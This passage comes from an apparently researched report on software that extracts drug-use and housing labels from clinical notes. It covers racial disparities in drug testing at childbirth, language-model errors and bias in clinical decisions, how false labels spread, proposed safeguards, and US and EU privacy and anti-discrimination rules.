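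A rough calculation from these figures, using each group's own rate of recorded substance use, gives testing rates of about 22% for Black patients and 11% for white patients. If white patients had a recorded history of substance use as often as Black patients did, their testing rate would rise to about 18%. Roughly two-thirds of the racial gap in testing therefore comes from differences in how often substance use is on record, and the rest from staff treating similar records differently.

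A false label would not necessarily raise a patient's chance of being tested from 5% to 70%, because many patients with a recorded history also disclosed drug use when asked. The recorded history also included diagnoses made as late as delivery, so some of those diagnoses may have resulted from the test.

Among tested patients with a recorded history, 58.3% of Black patients and 66.7% of white patients had a positive result. This suggests that staff tested Black patients on weaker grounds, but some of the white patients' positive results may reflect treatment for opioid addiction. The test also detects methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe for that addiction, and opioid histories were much more common among white patients.

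*A Retrospective Cohort Study of Disparities in Urine Drug Testing* provides similar evidence from 6,240 births at another hospital. Black patients had about twice the odds of being drug tested during pregnancy but were no more likely to test positive (odds ratio 0.95).

In *Incidence of Newborn Drug Testing and Variations by Birthing Parent Race*, the odds of a newborn being tested were almost 16 times as high if the parent had a recorded diagnosis for drug use. The odds were 2.72 times as high for babies of Black parents as for babies of white parents. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses, insurance, earlier tests and other factors reduced this ratio to 1.31. If clinicians record drug use more readily for Black parents, the adjusted ratio understates the disparity, because the adjustment assumes the diagnoses are accurate.

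### From a true statement to a child welfare report

A hospital in St Louis, Missouri, reduced this harm by changing which facts led to a test. State law requires hospitals to report a positive test at delivery for any illegal or non-prescribed drug, including cannabis. In October 2022 the hospital stopped accepting cannabis use alone, or limited prenatal care, as a reason for testing. The ordering software also began to require a reason from an approved list. Azimi, Trammel and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Equity in Urine Drug Screening Policies in Labor and Delivery*, compared the 16 months before and after the change.

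| Share of deliveries | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug test | 23.2% | 4.5% | 11.1% | 3.6% |
| Report to child protective services | 11.3% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Non-prescribed drug other than cannabis found | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

Before the change, the hospital tested Black patients twice as often but found drugs such as heroin or cocaine at similar rates in both groups. Most of the additional positive tests among Black patients were for cannabis alone. These patients had often told staff about their cannabis use, so the record was accurate, and the harm came from the hospital's rule for acting on it. Azimi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 196 of 197 patients who tested positive for cannabis on such a test took their babies home, which suggests that these tests identified very few children in danger.

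The hospital may have missed some drug use after it cut testing by three-quarters. It found non-prescribed drugs other than cannabis in 107 patients before the change and 88 after, a fall that could be due to chance. The share of newborns diagnosed with drug withdrawal barely changed, from 2.3% to 2.2%, so the hospital is unlikely to have missed many cases.

Extraction software could undo a reform like this. If it put cannabis and heroin into one field called "drug use", staff who relied on that field would again test patients because of a history that the hospital had decided to disregard, even if the extraction were accurate. Azimi and colleagues also warn that fear of being reported can keep pregnant women away from care, so women who are never tested may be harmed too.

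### Substance labels in child welfare files

Child welfare researchers already produce such labels on a large scale. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI, to read summaries of child maltreatment investigations from one Midwestern state. The model listed the kinds of substance involved in each case that an earlier step had marked as having a substance problem.

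A reviewer checked about 100 positive labels for each type of substance. All the alcohol and opioid labels were correct, as were 99% of those for cannabis and stimulants. But only 56% of the hallucinogen labels and 35% of the inhalant labels were correct. In one case, the model reported inhalant use because the file mentioned tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs", which were used for cocaine and heroin. Perron and colleagues exclude the hallucinogen and inhalant categories from further use.

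The high scores depend on a broad definition of a correct label. The instructions tell the model to mark a substance as present even if the file mentions it only in connection with treatment or recovery. Methadone treatment counts as "opioid", as does possessing naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses. A mother in stable treatment could therefore receive the same label as one who injects heroin every day. The label also applies to the whole case, so it does not identify which adult used the drug.

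The team ran the model twice on about 15,000 records and reported at least 92% agreement for every substance. Most of that agreement comes from records in which neither run found the substance. Of the 2,131 records labeled "stimulant" in at least one run, 484 (23%) received the label in only one. The share was 15% for opioids and 2% for cannabis. Almost all the stimulant labels that the reviewer checked were correct, so the disagreements probably reflect mentions that one run missed.

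Perron and colleagues propose the labels for tracking trends and for research, where such errors matter less than in a decision about one family. They do not report accuracy by race or what happened to the families. They show that an agency can cheaply label thousands of families on its own computers, but give no evidence that anyone has used the labels against a parent.

### When another model reads the note

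Hospitals increasingly ask language models for advice on diagnosis and treatment, and these models may react to a damaging note as the trainee doctors did. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They inserted up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt or that blamed or insulted the patient, and compared the models' treatment choices with those for a neutral note.

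All nine models tested chose less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single such sentence altered decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Asking the models to reason at length only partly reduced the effect. The main tests ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the effect may be smaller in a hospital that leaves reasoning on.

Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to wording alone, but some of their phrases also changed the facts. The neutral sickle cell note records that the patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them. The stigmatizing version calls him "narcotic dependent", which many readers would take to mean addiction. The experiment therefore combines the effects of a hostile tone and a possibly false label, and an extraction error could produce the false label without the hostile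 tone.

A label such as "homeless" can also lead a model to recommend more care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models answered questions about 1,000 emergency cases with different social descriptions added. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as unhoused, although the clinical details were the same. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found that ten models were also more likely to recommend mental health assessments for patients described as low-income (odds ratio 1.49) or unemployed (1.48). A doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient about depression, but an invasive procedure that the symptoms do not justify is harder to defend. If software extracted the label wrongly,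 a patient who is not homeless would face the same risk of an unjustified procedure.

Smaller models can give inconsistent answers even without an explicit label. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models on 300 medical exam questions, each written in three patient voices. In at least 32% of cases, even the best model answered correctly when the question was in one voice and wrongly when it was in another. Instructing the models to ignore writing style and irrelevant background made almost no difference.

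However, this model answered only 56% of the questions correctly, so its confidence in many answers was probably low, and any rewording might have changed them. The study had no control version that changed the style without adding social details, and no doctor checked whether the three versions were medically equivalent. The study is better evidence that small models are unreliable than that they are biased against poorer patients.

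Notes can also influence who gets housing. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used records of 471 homeless people and a fine-tuned version of Llama to predict the best housing each person would reach, from staying on the street to a permanent home. They compared the model's sensitivity for each racial and gender group with its overall sensitivity. Without notes, the largest difference was 21 percentage points. Adding machine-written summaries of outreach workers' notes reduced it to 10 points, with little change in accuracy. When the prompt also stressed each person's previous housing, the difference grew to 47 points.

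Lee and colleagues conclude that summaries can make predictions fairer, while emphasizing past housing can reinforce old inequalities. Both are possible, but the test set contained only about 71 people. If it had the same ratio of men to women as the full data, it included about 14 women, spread over four outcomes. In a group of four women, changing one prediction can shift sensitivity by 25 percentage points. The study also counts the placements people actually received as the correct answers, so if landlords or agencies had discriminated, a perfectly accurate model would reproduce that discrimination.

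### How a wrong label can spread

If software misreads "denies heroin" and enters "heroin use" in a patient's record, a doctor at the next admission may read that entry and write "history of heroin use" in a note. The error then looks like the doctor's own observation. Auditors who later check the software's label against that note will count the label as correct.

Because clinicians copy so much old text, the false sentence may soon appear in several notes. If someone corrects only one of them, a system that accepts any positive note will still label the patient a heroin user. The Wisconsin screener is similarly vulnerable because it calculates each score from all the notes available so far. If a doctor wrote in a note that the screener had flagged a patient for opioid misuse, the screener could even treat its own alert as new evidence.

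A machine-written summary that shortens "used cocaine in his 20s" to "cocaine use" makes past use appear current. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a checklist for judging such summaries. Reviewers record separately whether the original note and the summary contain stigmatizing language. A hospital could compare the two answers to see how often its software repeats, removes or adds such language. Reviewers using the checklist would not detect a politely worded false statement unless they also checked the facts.

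Rewriting a note in neutral language may not remove the harm. Huang and colleagues found that having models paraphrase the stigmatizing notes neutrally before choosing a treatment worked less well than letting them reason for longer. This may be because a faithful paraphrase keeps the original's claims, including false ones. A model can replace "narcotic dependent" with "opioid dependent", but it cannot determine from the note alone whether the patient is dependent at all.

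These routes are plausible, and each step occurs in ordinary records or in experiments. But none of this evidence comes from tracking an extracted label through a real record, so it does not show how often errors spread this way or whether they last longer for some groups of patients.

### Needs that stay invisible without extraction

Hospitals that don't use extraction software also miss patients. Zitu and colleagues cite a study in which diagnosis codes identified only 56% of confirmed opioid misuse cases in an emergency department and 31% among patients admitted to hospital. *Change in address in electronic health records* cites research in which staff completed the structured fields for social needs in fewer than 1% of visits. Clinicians' own judgement is not neutral either, as the drug tests at childbirth show.

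The most direct evidence again comes from Wisconsin. When planning the trial, Afshar and colleagues expected about 3% of inpatients to have an opioid use disorder. If that estimate was right, fewer than half of these patients could have seen an addiction specialist before the screener was introduced, even though the hospital had had a specialist service since 1991. At that rate, about 530 hospital stays during the trial would have involved an opioid use disorder. The screener flagged 157 stays, so even if every flag was correct, it identified only about 30% of the expected cases. The estimate may be too high, but the trial gives more reason to worry about missed patients than its headline results suggest.

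Extraction is most useful when a positive result is usually right and leads to an offer of help. In the Indianapolis survey, Vest and colleagues found that patients confirmed 80% of the software's flags for transport problems, making these flags nearly as reliable as those for unstable housing. Patients confirmed only 44% of the flags for financial strain. A social worker could still use the financial flags to decide whom to call, but a hospital that used them to decide who could afford a treatment would be wrong about most of the flagged patients.

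Wang and colleagues cite evidence that helping people with housing can reduce hospital admissions and emergency visits. But finding a need does not ensure that anyone meets it. *Change in address in electronic health records* states that follow-up is often poor for patients identified as homeless. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Inform Care Coordination*, a review of software for finding unmet social needs, describes two studies of referrals to social workers. One classified the help social workers gave, and the other examined which needs tended to occur together. To show that extraction benefits patients, researchers would also have to record who received housing, food or treatment because their records were flagged, and compare the results between groups.

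## Safeguards and rules

Errors can arise at any point between the clinic visit and a decision based on the extracted label, so no single safeguard prevents them all. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on social information from clinical notes, so the case for most of them depends on what is known about the errors they should prevent.

### Asking everyone, and recording when nobody asked

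If clinics asked every patient the same questions about alcohol, drugs, housing and money, they would know how many people in each group answered and how many said yes. They would also get information about patients nobody would otherwise have asked, which better software cannot provide.

Hospitals find it difficult to ask every patient, and both UNC Health and Rush missed many. If the questions took three minutes, a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year would need 2,500 hours of staff time. Asking everyone also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The Pennsylvania maternity wards asked every patient about substance use, but staff still tested Black patients more often than white patients with similar records.

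A labelling guide can help by separating "not mentioned" from "no", as SHAC's does, if the database also keeps them separate. The invented example below has 1,000 patients in each group.

| Drug use in the notes | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 40 |
| No | 360 | 760 |
| Not mentioned | 600 | 200 |
| Rate if "not mentioned" counts as "no" | 4% | 4% |
| Rate among patients with an answer | 10% | 5% |

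The true rates may differ from 10% and 5%, because clinicians may ask mainly the patients they suspect of using drugs. But the full table shows that the notes cover drug use for twice as many patients in group B as in group A, a difference hidden by the equal rates of 4%. The extra category takes little storage, though researchers then have to decide how to handle patients without an answer. Software may also fail to use the option, as when models mistook drinking for drug use even though they could have answered "not applicable".

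### Counterfactual training data

Developers can also train a model on pairs of notes that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. One note might read "Drinks wine with dinner. Denies drugs" and the other "Denies drugs", with drug use labelled "none" in both. If the model gives different answers, training adjusts it. Demographic injection uses similar pairs, but only to test a finished model.

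*A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) recommends this method for differences in race, gender or dialect. Its main evidence is a 2019 study by Kaushik and colleagues, in which models that judge whether a text is positive or negative relied less on misleading cues when trained on such pairs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more study in clinical text. On SHAC, ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the alcohol gap more than any prompt did. Paired training on alcohol might therefore narrow it further, but none of the SHAC experiments tried it.

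In the paper's example, a model gives "Black male, noncompliant" a higher risk score than "White male, noncompliant". Paired training would teach the model to score the two notes equally, but it would not correct for clinicians using "noncompliant" more often for Black patients. Suppose clinicians use the word for 20% of Black patients and 10% of white patients who miss the same number of doses. If the word adds 10 points to the score, Black patients will still score one point higher on average, because the word appears in both versions of every training pair.

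Zhu and colleagues warn that the method needs a lot of computing power and is hard to apply to large datasets. Creating a version of each of SHAC's 4,405 sections for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups would produce 35,240 sections. People would also have to check the rewritten notes, because changing "he" to "she" in a note about prostate cancer produces nonsense.

### Separate decision thresholds

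Some classifiers give each patient a score, and the hospital flags everyone above a threshold. If the software misses Black patients more often, the hospital could set the threshold at 0.35 for Black patients and 0.50 for white patients. Adjusting the scores in a similar way removed the racial gap in missed cases for the opioid classifier. Separate thresholds are of little use for a prompted language model that returns only a label, because it gives no score to adjust.

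The ethical argument for separate thresholds is that the same score may indicate different levels of risk in different groups. If a score of 0.35 for a Black patient indicates the same chance of opioid misuse as 0.50 for a white patient, using a single threshold means treating patients with equal needs unequally. The argument against separate thresholds is that two patients with the same score would receive different treatment because of their race. The hospital would also need to know each patient's race, which Zhu and colleagues say is often missing or unreliable in records. Lowering the threshold for one group would also lead to more false labels in that group, along with more offers of treatment.

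The legal objection has become stronger in the United States. In July 2026 the federal health department, HHS, changed its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law that prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It argued that the old regulations encouraged "race-based decision-making". According to LeadingAge, an association of services for older people, HHS also removed a provision that had allowed organisations to give race special consideration to reach groups they were underserving. A hospital could have cited that provision to defend a lower threshold for Black patients. HHS didn't mention decision thresholds in its announcement, so it is unclear how a court would treat them.

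Developers can avoid this problem by finding the phrases the software misses in one group and training it to recognize them in all patients' records. For example, the Sydney model often missed indirect mentions of past injecting.

### A quotation, a date and a source for every label

Developers can require software to copy the exact words that support each label. A simple program can then reject any label whose quoted words do not appear in the patient's note. This would catch most errors of the kind Dogan and colleagues saw in Llama-8B, which sometimes took facts from the examples in its prompt. A person can also check a quotation quickly. If each check took a minute, staff could have checked one quotation for each of the 157 hospital stays flagged in the Wisconsin trial in under three hours.

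Even when a model quotes a record accurately, the quotation may not support the label. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, Llama-70B had to copy out the phrases about drugs before choosing a label, yet it still often mistook drinking for drug use. A person or a second model therefore has to compare the quotation with the label, though a second model might rely on the same shortcut. Requiring explicit evidence can also cause a model to miss more facts, as happened when Wang and colleagues used a strict prompt in Boston.

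Each label should also include the date of the original statement, the type of note, the note's author and whether a person or software created the label. Staff could then see that "staying in a shelter" dates from March, and researchers could count a copied sentence only once. If someone corrected a sentence, the hospital could find every label based on it. The software could also skip text that repeats its own earlier alert.

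Because clinicians copy old text into new notes, software would have to trace each sentence to its first appearance, perhaps with a search like the one Steinkamp and colleagues used to find duplicates. The hospital would also have to decide when each label expires. A housing label might expire after a few months, but an overdose can remain medically relevant for years. None of the studies in earlier sections tested whether keeping dates and sources reduces differences between groups.

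### Asking the patient first

A hospital can treat the software's result as provisional until a staff member has discussed it with the patient. A nurse might say that the notes mention a shelter and ask whether the patient still stays there. The patient could confirm the information, correct it or ask the hospital not to store it.

In the Indianapolis survey, staff could have removed the five or so false housing labels by having about 37 conversations. But they would not have spoken to some 500 other patients with unstable housing, because the software had not flagged them.

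Asking patients to confirm a label is riskier for drug use. Suppose software correctly labels 100 drug users in each of two groups. In the first group 90 confirm the label, but in the second only 60 do, because more of them fear a report to child protection services. The stored data would then miss 10 users in the first group and 40 in the second. Patients who confirm also give the hospital stronger evidence against them, so staff would have to explain beforehand who could see the answer.

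### Keeping the field away from punitive uses

The hospital can instead control who sees the label and what they may do with it. For example, it might show a housing field only to social workers and block the software that orders drug tests from reading a "drug use" field. The closest real example is the St Louis hospital that stopped accepting cannabis use alone as a reason for a drug test, although this was a rule for staff and did not involve extracted data.

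Restricting access can also harm patients, because a doctor who treats withdrawal or prescribes a sedative needs to know about drug use. The protection is also incomplete. Anyone who opens the note can still read the original sentence, and a hospital must still disclose information when a law or court order requires it.

### A fairness framework for substance use

Zhu and colleagues published their framework as an opinion article in June 2026. They define fairness as equitable performance across racial, economic and geographic groups, accounting for historical bias in the data. They recommend that developers test for bias and reduce it, consider the bias in clinical records when designing systems, and involve people who use drugs.

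The first recommendation has the best support. Zhu and colleagues cite the audit of the opioid classifier, which measured a racial gap on this kind of task and then removed it. But the audit covered only one classifier, and SMART-AI showed no such gap in missed cases.

The second rests more on argument. Zhu and colleagues write that "noncompliant" and "agitated" reflect clinicians' biased perceptions of Black patients rather than objective clinical differences. For this, they cite a general article on bias in language software. The large studies of clinical notes have mixed results on whether negative words are more common in notes about Black patients, and did not include checks of what patients had actually done.

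For the third, Zhu and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 0.2% of studies of AI in healthcare reported any community involvement. They also describe a project in which researchers analysed Reddit posts about xylazine, an animal sedative that has spread through the illegal drug supply, and then asked people who use drugs to check and explain the findings. The project shows that such cooperation is possible, but Zhu and colleagues cite no comparison of software built with and without this help.

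They suggest that people who use drugs could help choose research questions, label text, set safeguards and watch for errors after launch. These contributors could also explain slang such as "tranq" or *anestesia de caballo* ("horse anaesthetic"), though slang probably matters less in clinical notes than on Reddit, because clinicians write the notes. People who use drugs may be more helpful in deciding who should see a label, since they know what happens when the wrong person sees it.

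Zhu and colleagues call for fair pay for participants, agreements on data use and explicit limits on how anyone may use the software's output. They warn that participation could increase stigma or surveillance without these safeguards. Smaller health systems may also struggle to organise participation, they warn.

### Why much drug information has no special protection

The strictest US privacy rules on drug use, 42 CFR Part 2, cover records from federally assisted programmes that diagnose or treat addiction or refer people for treatment. In a general hospital, they apply to units that present themselves as addiction services and to staff whose main job is addiction care. They usually don't cover an emergency doctor's note that a patient "uses cocaine at weekends". A family doctor's note that a patient takes methadone is usually not covered either, although the methadone clinic's own record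 is.

HIPAA, the general US health privacy law, still protects such notes, but it allows hospitals to use them for treatment, payment and their own operations without the patient's permission.

HHS revised Part 2 in 2024, and organisations have had to comply with the revised version since February 2026. Patients can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. Hospitals and insurers that receive records under this consent can mostly share them further under HIPAA's looser rules. But nobody may use the records in legal proceedings against the patient without the patient's consent or a court order.

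Part 2 does not stop staff from reporting suspected child abuse or neglect when state law requires it. Even if Part 2 had covered the St Louis patients' records, it would not have prevented the hospital's initial reports to child protective services.

An extractor that reads every note can combine protected and ordinary information in one "opioid use" field. The hospital then needs to know which note each label came from, because protected information remains protected after extraction.

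### The rule against discriminatory decision tools

Section 92.210 of Title 45 of the US federal regulations prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers organisations that receive federal health funding, including most hospitals. The official text, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), defines these tools as anything, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions.

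Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use variables measuring any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The Kaiser housing software would probably fall under this duty if a hospital used it for care, because one of its rules relies on the patient's recorded sex. It is less clear whether software that reads free text "uses" race when a note mentions it. Models can also infer race from other words in a note, but the duty to find tools does not clearly cover this kind of inference.

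The rule could cover more tools because the definition of disability includes having a record of an impairment or being regarded as having one. Addiction can count as a disability, although US law gives less protection to people who currently use illegal drugs. Homelessness and low income are not protected characteristics, so a hospital could use software that works badly for homeless patients without breaching the rule, unless the errors also amounted to discrimination on a protected ground.

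Section 92.210 remains in force. A federal court struck down parts of the regulations that dealt with gender identity, but Section 92.210 is not on the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026). In June, HHS (2026) announced that the regulations' core protections still applied.

The change to Title VI has nevertheless made the rule harder to interpret. HHS no longer treats unintended racial disparities as violations under its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge notes that the change is limited to Title VI, but section 92.210 implements a law that borrows its racial protections from Title VI. It is therefore unclear whether a hospital breaches section 92.210 if its software makes more errors for Black patients without anyone intending it. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when investigating intentional discrimination. The rule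 does not explicitly require hospitals to measure error rates by group or publish them.

### Disclosure rules that end in December 2026

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to disclose whether a tool used data on demographics or social determinants of health.

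The HTI-5 rule, finalised in October 2026, removes this requirement and the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter from the US Government Accountability Office to Congress.

The government argued that clinicians rarely read these disclosures and that the requirement discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic agrees that clinicians rarely read them but objects that they were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. Most public comments opposed removing the requirement. After December, a hospital that wants to know how a tool performs for different groups will have to demand the information in its contract, and a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

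The disclosure rules applied only to tools offered within certified software, so a hospital that built its own extractor, or a university that used one for research, could fall outside them.

### Seeing and correcting a label

HIPAA gives patients the right to see the records that a hospital or insurer uses to make decisions about them. This should include an extracted "drug use" field if doctors rely on it, but usually not a separate research database. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new rule sets a 15-day deadline for access, down from 30. The rule also covers sharing information with social services, which could help a patient get housing but could also spread a false label beyond the hospital.

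Patients can also ask a hospital to correct their record. The hospital normally has 60 days to respond and may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then add a statement of disagreement. If the hospital accepts the correction, it must make reasonable efforts to inform others who may rely on the wrong information.

HIPAA's correction process was not designed for software that rereads old notes. A hospital can add a correction without deleting the original sentence, so an extractor that processes the old note again may create the same false label. To prevent this, the hospital would have to link the correction to the original sentence and configure the software to ignore that sentence. Patients also have to know about a label before they can challenge it, and the right to request records does not ensure that anyone tells them.

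### European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category that organisations may process only on specific grounds, such as medical care, explicit consent or research with safeguards. This protection applies whether an addiction clinic or an emergency doctor wrote the note. Information about drug use in a medical record normally counts as health data, but housing status on its own may not. People can require organisations to correct inaccurate data, usually within a month. They also have some protection against significant decisions made entirely by software.

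The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will make it easier for researchers to reuse health records, including information on social and behavioural factors. It prohibits using data obtained this way to make decisions that harm individuals, such as refusing them insurance or raising their premiums. The rules on reuse start to apply in 2029, or later for some kinds of data.

### Research, care and insurance

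| Rule | Research | Care | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 CFR Part 2 | Applies to records from addiction programmes | Same | Same, if they receive such records |
| HIPAA | Applies to hospital records, but a review board can waive the need for patients' permission | Applies, and consent is not required | Applies to health insurers, but generally not to life insurers |
| Section 92.210 | Does not apply unless the tool supports clinical decisions | Applies | Applies when the tool supports clinical decisions |
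| US disclosure rules (most end on 28 December 2026) | Do not apply to separate research tools | Apply to predictive tools in certified software | Do not apply to insurers' own tools |
| GDPR | Applies, with some exemptions | Applies | Applies |

Section 92.210 of the US regulations concerns only tools that support clinical decisions. Research can still fall under the broader ban on discrimination, because the regulations count clinical research as a health activity.

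Whether section 92.210 applies to a health insurer's tool depends largely on what counts as a clinical decision. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes tools that assess whether treatment is medically necessary among those covered. A separate section of the regulations prohibits discrimination in insurance coverage generally. A life insurer can usually obtain medical records with an applicant's permission, and neither HIPAA nor section 92.210 would normally stop it from running an extractor on them.

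Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatment requests shows why insurers' tools need checking, although it tested treatment decisions rather than the extraction of social information. According to Nonalgorithmic, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. The public learned about these reversals only because Medicare had kept records and a lawsuit forced it to release them.
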